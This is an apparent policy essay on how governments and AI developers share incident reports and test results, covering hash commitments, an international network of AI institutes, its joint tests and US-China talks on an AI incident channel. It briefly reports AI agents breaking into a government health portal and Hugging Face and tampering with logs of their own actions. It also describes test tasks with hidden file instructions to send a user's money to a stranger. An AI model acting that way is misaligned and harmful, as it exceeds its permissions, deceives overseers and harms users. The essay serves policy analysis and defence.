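The nearest substitute for a partner's report is the victim's own logs, which is how Hugging Face discovered the July attack. But Services Australia apparently noticed nothing, and the government is investigating why its systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Logs also tend to show a break-in but not who was responsible, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with some of the logs of their own actions.

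Logs from many victims can still provide an estimate of how much a partner leaves out. Suppose victims abroad find 10 intrusions by a country's AI agents and that country's government reports 12, with 6 on both lists. The government reported 60% of the intrusions the victims found, so its 12 reports imply about 20 intrusions in all. The victims found only half of the 12 it reported, well short of the 83% detection rate that the small institute needed in the earlier example. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If both victims and developers miss the stealthiest intrusions, the true total is higher than 20.

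An institute can check a partner's evaluation results on open-weight models by repeating the tests, which may also uncover a dangerous ability that the partner left out of its report. These checks take more attempts than testers often make. If a partner reports that a model succeeds 30% of the time and the true rate is 60%, the partner and the institute each need about 42 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The institute cannot learn about incidents or unreleased models this way.

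A sealed commitment lets a partner keep a record secret for now and prove later that it hasn't altered it. It could work as follows:

1. At the end of each month, the partner writes down every incident it knows of, or that it knows of none, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and sends the institute only the fingerprint.
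3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, for instance after a software maker has repaired a flaw, the partner sends the file itself.
4. The institute runs the file through the same function. If the fingerprints match, the partner hasn't changed a single character since it sent the first one.

Without the random number, the institute could guess the contents by computing the fingerprint of "no incidents in March" and comparing it with the one the partner sent. The institute should also accept only one fingerprint a month, since a partner that could send several might prepare different versions and later reveal the most flattering one.

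If OpenAI had sent Australia a fingerprint (a hash) of its records at the end of August, Australia could have confirmed in September that they already included the Medicare breach. The fingerprints for June and July would have matched files that didn't mention the breach, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. A fingerprint shows that a file is unchanged but not that it is true or complete, so a dishonest developer could have left the breach out of the August file too and claimed to have discovered it later. Fingerprints are still useful against a dishonest partner, because if a leaked email later shows what the partner knew in August, the partner can't rewrite the August file without Australia noticing.

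Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could look for what it left out of its reports. They would have to search the logs with software and choose the searches themselves, because a random sample would probably miss rare incidents. If one agent run in a million contains an incident, a sample of 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about three million runs. The company would also have to let the evaluators look at any period they liked, whereas OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to a single week in July. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the California law doesn't protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation if they make a report, so evaluators there would be taking a risk. A foreign government would also have to get its own people into the building or trust evaluators whom the company had chosen.

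A neutral clearing house could instead collect reports from both developers and victims and match them. In July, a clearing house with Hugging Face's log could have asked every developer to search for the same activity before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, took a step towards this by announcing the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Members must report unauthorised access to other people's systems, including near misses, and preserve the prompts and records of what the agent did. This reporting threshold is much lower than California's, but it applies only to organisations that join.

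California's Cal OES could do some of this matching, because its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both developers and the public to submit confidential reports. An international clearing house would be harder to set up, because China's limits on telling foreigners about undisclosed software flaws would apply even to a flaw that a Chinese company's own AI agent had just used to escape.

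## Sharing within networks of many unequal members

An international clearing house would ask many governments to contribute without knowing what they would get back. Ten governments and institutions already share test methods this way through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network relies on diffuse reciprocity, in which members contribute to the group without expecting a matching return from any one member.

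### The international network

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it under that name in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members plan to share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", so each decides for itself what to send. The statement sets no minimum contribution and no penalty for sending nothing.

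The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. A network that concentrates on methods does little to help a country that needs an urgent warning.

China is not a member. Its AI safety association formed three months after the network launched, but politics is now the bigger obstacle. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with that aim is unlikely to invite Beijing. India is not a member either, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February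 2026.

A large member can gain from a network without receiving many reports, as the same NIST statement shows. The network's first points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidelines on automated testing. If nine partners test models roughly as CAISI does, CAISI can compare their results with its own, and American companies face fewer unfamiliar tests abroad.

### Three joint tests

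The network has published three joint testing exercises. Members contributed very different things to them.

| | Llama test | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | 2025 |
| **Models tested** | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed open and closed models |
| **Languages** | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak tasks |
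| **Who ran tests** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (cyber) |
| **Other contributions** | Comments from other members | Translation and human grading by members | New tasks from France and Kenya; translation and grading; analysis of cyber transcripts by Kenya, Canada, South Korea and others |

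The Llama test used public benchmarks that were already too easy, because the three institutes wanted to see whether they could reproduce each other's results. At first they couldn't, and on school mathematics problems Singapore scored the model at 89.9% while the United States scored it at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they shared code and logs and reviewed the transcripts together. The difference came from limits on the length of the model's answers and from how the software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about six in ten of the errors it had counted came from the test set-up.

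The gap was wider on a reading-comprehension benchmark, where the British team measured the model at 73.3% and the American team at 82.7%. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model. An institute with more staff can therefore make the same model look more capable, which matters when a partner compares two countries' reports.

The language test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore led the test and that members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A Japanese research institute had written some of the original prompts. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in the other languages than in English,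 though they stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The agent test gave models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others an innocent user asked the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent that failed to complete a harmless task could also fail the test.

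Canada's work on Farsi shows why that matters. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks about leaking private information. Canadian reviewers read the transcripts and concluded that this was because the models were not fluent enough in Farsi to carry out the hidden instructions. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Kenya graded the Kiswahili results and wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some that mentioned the mobile-money service M-Pesa. The smaller model refused none of the 29 openly malicious Kiswahili requests involving private information. Human graders were also harder to replace in Kiswahili. Grades from two other AI models differed from human grades in about 23% and 28% of cases across all languages, but in about 38% and 42% of cases in Kiswahili.

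The participants divided the work differently for the cyber tasks. Britain, the EU and Australia ran them on two open models, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The United States was not a participant, but the testers used CAISI's published code for one of the two benchmarks.

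### Joint work or exchanged documents

The Llama test is the best evidence that joint work can be a better way to reciprocate than sending a document. If Singapore and the United States had only exchanged reports, each might have concluded that the other was careless, or that they had tested different versions of the model. They found out why their results differed only because they looked at each other's code.

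The agent test unintentionally provides another example. In the detailed analysis, model E did worse when the testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while model F hardly changed. The summary of findings and UK AISI's web page about the test both swap the two models, so a partner who received only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

Joint work also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether contributions are equal. Kenya and Britain didn't have to agree how many fraud tasks equal one cyber run, since both received the whole result. A member also finds it harder to pass off poor work when its partners use it the same week. Staff at a small institute learn methods that they could not learn from a finished report.

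However, these tests carried little risk. As far as the reports show, the models were already available to the public, and the members chose to study methods more than dangers. The tests have not shown that ten governments could jointly test an unreleased model for its ability to make weapons. Joint tests also take months of staff time, so they cannot replace a short written warning about a stolen password. They are most useful for teaching partners how to test and for finding out why their results differ.

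### The American-British memorandum

Britain and the United States went further in a bilateral memorandum, signed in April 2024, under which their institutes would share information and jointly develop evaluations, according to The Logic. Britain had started testing earlier, but it had trouble getting access to models even though eight developers had agreed in 2023 to let it check their products before launch. The American institute reached its own understandings with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Britain could therefore help the American institute with testing and get help with access to models.

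The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December 2024. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, which are more sensitive subjects than the wider network has tested. The partnership required trusting fewer people, and two companies were willing to cooperate.

Both institutes have kept cooperating through a change of American administration and changes to their own names, and they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But Moonshot had published that model, so either institute could have tested it alone. Evaluating Mythos 5 together would have been a harder test of the partnership, because the United States had barred foreign nationals from using it in June.

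Other members have made side agreements too. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions a $1 million partnership with UK AISI, signed in July 2025, to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Such agreements let willing members move faster, but also give them less reason to share their best work with the whole group.

### The companies' agreement

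The Frontier Model Forum has fewer members than the network, and they resemble each other more. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 all member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and a later *Progress Update* describe these as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

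The firms have good reason to share the first two. Attackers who jailbreak one company's model can try the same method on all the others, so a warning protects the recipient and does the sender little harm once it has fixed its own model. Firms have more to lose by telling a competitor about a dangerous new capability. The Forum reports that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but it is the Forum's own account, and outsiders cannot tell from it which firms contributed.

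Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full text is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the members enforce it. Six firms may not need much enforcement. They hire from each other and face the same attackers, and each would probably notice if another never shared anything.

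Governments are outside this exchange unless a company decides to brief them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as informal and shaped by mutual agreement, and wants clearer legal protection for companies that give them. A foreign institute has even less access, because it depends on the briefed government to pass the warning on. Smaller companies affected by an incident, such as Hugging Face, are also outside the exchange.

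### What lower-income countries offer and ask for

Kenya is the only African member of the network. Its part in the joint tests suggests that lower-income countries can contribute languages, knowledge of local crime, and experience of how AI behaves in services that richer countries don't have. They can also report incidents that nobody else would see. For example, an AI agent may mishandle M-Pesa payments for months before anyone in London hears of it.

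Languages give these countries limited bargaining power, because other members can sometimes supply the same languages. Canada has residents who speak Farsi and Singapore has residents who speak Hindi, so they supplied the work in those languages. In the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced the payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. But someone who works with local fraud cases is more likely than an expatriate translator to know which scams to test for, so Kenya's ten tasks were probably harder to replace than its translations.

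Many countries also have limited experience with AI deployment for now. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts, reports estimated AI adoption below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Fewer users mean fewer incidents to report, so a country may have the most information to offer only after it has suffered the most harm.

In return, these countries mainly want access to advanced models, training for their staff and computing power. The founders promised to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, but only "where appropriate", which again leaves the decision to the giver.

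Critics object that data leaves poor countries and little comes back. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used it to build a safety filter. The joint tests are a better deal for Kenya, since its institute took part in the analysis and put its name on the report. If developers improve their safeguards in Kiswahili, Kenyans will benefit directly.

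Yet the published report identifies the models only by letters. Kenya's institute presumably knows which one accepted all 29 malicious requests, but a bank in Mombasa can't find out from the report which model to avoid. The members may have feared that naming the models would turn a study of methods into a ranking. They could still have given the names privately to regulators and public services in the countries that did the grading. This would have taken very little effort and answered part of the criticism.

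In September 2024 China announced its own plan for AI capacity-building, which promised developing countries training and help with infrastructure. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. These proposals address poorer countries' requests more directly than a mission statement about measurement does. But a government could accept training and infrastructure without receiving evaluation results or incident reports, and so still know little about AI failures in China.

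The India summit had a similar emphasis. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), records that participants endorsed a virtual network of institutions using AI for science. Its members will share knowledge about making discoveries. This may help research in poorer countries, but it does not commit anyone to reveal a dangerous test result.

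Every government has a seat at the United Nations, including China's and those without a testing institute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel can summarise published research for countries that lack the staff to follow it. Neither body can make a company or a state disclose unpublished information, and governments are unlikely to volunteer details of a cyber weakness to a meeting of 193 states.

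### Free riders

In a large group, a member can use what the others share and send nothing. Suppose ten institutes each produce one report a year. Preparing a report for the others takes 10 working days, and each report saves every other institute 4 days. If the others all share, a member saves 36 days whether or not it sends its own report. Withholding that report saves the member another 10 days, but the other nine lose 36 days between them.

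The damage depends on why the member is silent. An institute that has nothing to send does the others no harm by reading their reports. If they excluded it, it would lose 36 days a year and they would save nothing. But if an institute could contribute and chooses not to, it deprives the others of a useful report and may also persuade them to stop contributing.

Such losses can spread. In a network of ten, the first member might contribute regardless of what the others do, the second only if at least one other member contributes, the third only if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine. If the sixth member stops contributing, the tenth, ninth, eighth and seventh stop in turn, leaving five contributors. If the first member stops instead, everyone else eventually stops too. A network can therefore depend heavily on one or two institutes that would share regardless of what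 others do.

The real network has held up better than this example. The United States did not take part in the language or agent tests, yet the other nine carried on and made the agent test their largest so far. Singapore did much of the work in both, and it had its own reasons to, since the tests covered languages that its people speak and ran on its testing software. The United States wasn't simply a free rider, because the cyber testers used its code.

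One remedy is to set a minimum contribution for every member. The joint tests suggest that working time would be a fairer measure than the number of reports, which would favour large institutes. In the agent test, people had to grade 312 transcripts for each language, 156 per model. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about seven working days. A network could ask every member for two weeks of work a year and let each choose between grading, translating, writing test tasks and running tests. A member could still grade carelessly, so two members should grade some of the same transcripts.

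Another remedy is to divide members into tiers and give more sensitive information to those that contribute more or can protect it better. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. This approach sorts information instead of members and guarantees small institutes a share. If the network sorted members by how much they sent, Kenya might lose the reports it needs to send more. Tiers based on security are easier to defend, provided richer members help pay for the required secure computers and staff checks.

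Open publication removes the free-rider problem in a different way, because the publisher no longer expects to exclude anyone. In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated testing of language models. Any institute, including China's, can use it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members hope the guidance will make different evaluators' results easier to compare. Each new user adds to that benefit, so members gain even from users who give nothing back.

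This works for general methods but not for everything an institute knows. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, but did not settle what evaluators should withhold. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, recommends "selective disclosure", or withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Publishing the questions in a cyber test can do both. Members still have to decide whom they trust with such material and what they want in return.

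## The US-China talks, 2024 to 2026, and whether sharing should be conditional

China does not belong to the international network, so the United States and China have to settle separately what each will share and what it wants in return. They have discussed AI on and off since November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and authorised official talks on the dangers of AI.

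### From Geneva to Beijing

The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent a large team with technical expertise, and China sent mainly diplomats. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese side soon turned the conversation to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

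Different delegations could have fixed a mismatch between the teams, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, offers a less hopeful explanation. He says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they cared more about using AI throughout the economy than about building a system that equals humans at every intellectual task, so losing control of such a system seemed a remote danger to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was so indifferent to building one. He thinks China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose a different goal. Both men worked for the American side, and a Chinese participant might reply that Washington wanted to discuss every AI risk but not the policy that hurt China most.

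In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement was easy to make because neither side had to share information or accept inspections, and each had good reasons to follow the rule anyway. It showed that the two governments could state a common position on AI, but not that they could exchange information.

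Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, officials from both countries quietly explored an emergency channel for AI. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

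The leaders also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes as based on "fairness and reciprocity". According to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the two governments disagreed from the start about what this meant. They created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips and export controls. AI safety would therefore have its own talks, while export controls, China's main complaint about AI policy, had no obvious place on any agenda.

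Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing the AI race, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further, which it did in November.

### The September agreement

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on chips and chip-making equipment. China's trade negotiator called the talks "not bad". Chinese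 officials did not publicly respond to the proposal, although Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

Within a week, the leaders agreed to set up the channel. Each government published its own list of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

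| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | An exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
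| **Use of "super intelligence"** | Both sides agreed to it | The term does not appear |

The two versions agree on nearly every substantive point. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" on the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but that falls short of adopting it. The difference in wording hardly matters as long as American officials use "super intelligence" to mean any AI. If they used it only for exceptionally powerful systems, the two governments would have promised to report different incidents.

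But neither text obliges anyone to send anything. Two delegations can exchange views without mentioning a test result, and a communication channel lets a government warn its rival but doesn't require it to. The same Chinese list includes a tariff agreement with a precise standard of equivalence, under which each country will cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The same officials negotiated both subjects, but they set no standard for a fair exchange on AI.

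The two governments also describe their wider relationship differently. China's list of principles is "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes only the last two. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect means accepting each other's sovereignty, political system, core interests and major concerns. This definition is broad enough that Beijing could say Washington had broken the terms of the relationship by selling arms to Taiwan, even if Washington had sent every AI warning on time.

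### The speech, the chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said more about the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This went further than the September texts, which do not mention testing, but it still concerned methods rather than test results.

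He also wanted a relationship based on balance and reciprocity, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which cites the Indian newspaper The Hindu. He was describing relations with China as a whole, and in the same speech he called the American trade deficit a source of tension. It would therefore be wrong to read the phrase as requiring a Chinese AI report in return for every American one.

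Six days later, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import such chips could rent time on them in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent was offering to cooperate with China on AI safety while his department was helping to restrict its access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

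Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

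Bessent announced another understanding the same day and described it in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the drones would break the first version of the rule but comply with the second. Outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement.

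By early December 2026, no published account of a separate November round of the dialogue had turned up, nor had any announcement that the governments had cancelled it. They may have met privately, or they may count Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting there was meant to advance the dialogue. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026).

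### The incident channel, term by term

An agreement to exchange warnings needs at least six terms. The table shows how many the two governments had publicly settled by early December.

| Term | What officials have announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **What is to be shared** | Communication about AI incidents | Published |
| | Practices for testing models before release | Stated orally by Bessent |
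| **Reporting threshold** | Incidents serious enough to be national security events | Stated orally by Bessent; no public Chinese answer |
| **Responsible office** | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but neither text names an office to send or receive warnings | Unknown |
| **Standard of equivalence** | General principles for the whole relationship, none for AI | Unknown |
| **Means of checking** | Nothing | Unknown |
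| **Remedy for silence** | Nothing | Unknown |

Bessent's threshold leaves much to judgement. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had instead broken into a Chinese health ministry's server, again with no sign that it had reached patient records, American officials could in good faith call this a minor data breach. Chinese officials would probably see an American program on a government server as a national security event, and would take Washington's silence for concealment. The trigger that Triolo expects, unauthorised access by an AI agent, would leave less room for dispute, but neither country yet requires its companies to report every such event.

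The missing office matters because of the gap between expertise and authority in both countries. A Treasury official who received a Chinese warning at night would have to find someone who could understand it. In the Medicare case, even within a single government, Australia took nine days to get OpenAI's notice from a mailbox to its AI Safety Institute.

It would suit warnings to give both sides the same duty to report, but they would rarely issue equal numbers. If American laboratories run more of the most capable agents, the United States might honestly report ten incidents in a year and China two. An American official who expected equal numbers would accuse China of cheating, and a Chinese official might conclude that American laboratories are careless. The governments could avoid both mistakes by agreeing in advance that unequal numbers are not evidence of cheating or carelessness.

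A crisis line may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. The September list includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but no such promise for AI.

### The case for sharing without a return

Matt Sheehan, with his idea of safety in parallel, and MacCarthy and Schonander, in their 2026 article on urgent AI risks, think the United States and China should not make safety work wait for a bargain. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

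1. Each country benefits from making its own AI safer, whatever the other does.
2. Each country also benefits when the other's AI becomes safer.
3. When governments bargain over safety measures, they end up with half-hearted ones.
4. Each should therefore take its own measures and share what it learns, without demanding a return.

Each side gains from its own safety, because a country whose AI agents escape usually suffers some of the harm itself. China's behaviour is good evidence of this. Without any promise from Washington, Chinese regulators built a system of mandatory registration and testing, and in October Moonshot limited the cyberattack abilities of its new Kimi model.

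The premise fails for measures that reduce a country's lead. Suppose that testing a model for an extra month would prevent 10 units of expected damage to the United States, and that American officials value a month's lead over China at 15. If only the United States waited, it would lose 5 units overall, so officials would release the model. If China also waited a month, the lead would stay the same and the United States would gain the full 10. Many Americans do value the lead this highly. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

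The premise holds better for measures that take little time. A laboratory that requires two people to approve any copying of a model's parameters is safer from theft, and it loses almost nothing if its competitors don't do the same. Even then, self-interest only gives a country a reason to adopt a measure, so the argument needs its next premise to explain why the country should tell a rival about it.

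**A safer rival is a benefit.** Bessent unintentionally supported this argument when he told CNBC in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence was to stay ahead. If Chinese models are dangerous to Americans, then Americans gain when Moonshot or DeepSeek makes its models harder to misuse, and America can still stay ahead.

The benefit depends on the rival using what it receives. In April 2026, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which trains a new model on an existing one's answers. The office said they deliberately removed the safeguards, but it did not accuse Beijing of approving. Developers who remove safeguards deliberately will not want instructions for building them. A laboratory that lacks safeguards because it doesn't know how to make them work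 is a better recipient, but Washington may find it hard to tell the two apart. Even with a willing recipient, Sheehan's 25-to-2 rule accounts only for how much a method adds to safety and capability, not for how much a rival's army might come to rely on the safer model.

**A government that treats safety measures as concessions has a reason to delay them and to do no more than it promised.** Suppose a system for monitoring agents would save the United States 10 units a year and cost 4 units a year to run. If Washington holds it back for two years in the hope of a Chinese concession, it loses 12 units, so the concession has to be worth more than that. Beijing has little reason to offer one, since it can see that Washington would benefit from the system anyway.

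However, this premise is the weakest of the three as a general claim about bargaining. New START was a hard bargain, yet it sustained a daily exchange of data for more than a decade. Indonesia won better terms for poorer countries by withholding virus samples. The AI talks fit the premise, because two years of diplomacy have produced very little that is binding. But mistrust and a change of president, among other explanations, fit the outcome just as well, and there is no evidence of what unconditional sharing would have achieved over the same period.

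The conclusion is therefore convincing for warnings, and for methods that the giver loses little by sharing and that protect it when the rival adopts them. It does not follow for a delay in releasing models, which may be worthwhile only if both countries accept it. A country that shares without asking for anything in return can still make further sharing depend on how the information is used. Washington could give Chinese laboratories a safety method on these terms and stop sending improvements if the Chinese military turned it into a weapon.

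### Agreed limits, red lines and the American lead

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who works on technology policy, wants the talks to aim at constraints that both governments accept. This can be better than parallel action because, as in the example of the month's extra testing, each country may be willing to wait only if the other does. His approach is conditional, so it needs a way to check compliance, which the September texts don't provide. The suspicion that Sullivan describes is another obstacle, since a limit on capabilities would favor the country that is ahead. The closest thing to an agreed constraint so far is the understanding on military decisions, which is unwritten and has no announced way to check compliance.

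Paul Triolo has a more modest aim. He wants a mechanism for handling crises and a set of red lines, meaning acts that both governments agree to treat as unacceptable. This requires less trust than a limit on development, because the two sides only have to talk after something has gone wrong. It also gives officials a list to consult during a crisis. That list is hard to write. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, negotiators might draw red lines around dramatic events that never happen and leave out an AI agent that quietly enters a power company's network.

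President Trump has refused to share AI knowledge with China while the United States is ahead. This is reasonable for test results and advanced methods, since the country with the better laboratories usually has more to lose by disclosing them. The Los Angeles Times points to another risk, that China might ask for easier terms because it is behind. Washington now believes that its agreements with China on joining the World Trade Organization and, under Obama, on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage.

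The same lead is a poor reason to withhold warnings. The country with the most capable agents also has the most dangerous escapes, and the size of its lead would make a rival less inclined to believe that an escape was accidental. Sharing could also never begin under Trump's position. If China overtook the United States and adopted the same rule, Americans would have no better claim to Chinese results than China now has to American ones.

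Trump may be less opposed to cooperation than this suggests. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and within days he promised joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a deal between two leaders. Such a deal would depend heavily on both men remaining in office and on good terms.

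### China's official view and export controls

Chinese officials present the dialogue as part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the exchanges and called them an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in a fairer system of AI governance. Trump's dislike of global regulation makes a central UN role unlikely, but such a role would suit the many countries that are not included in a two-sided dialogue.

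After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more critical in November, telling Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the new chip rules to keep relations from getting worse, and that the United States should take concrete steps to undo the harm. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts probably reflects what Beijing wants foreigners to hear.

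Chinese officials have a serious argument for linking chip access to safety. Testing takes computing power, and a laboratory that cannot rent advanced chips abroad may have to choose between training its next model and testing the current one properly. Washington would then be asking China for better safety tests while making them harder to run. The American reply is that the same chips also train the models that worry Washington, and nobody can sell them for testing alone.

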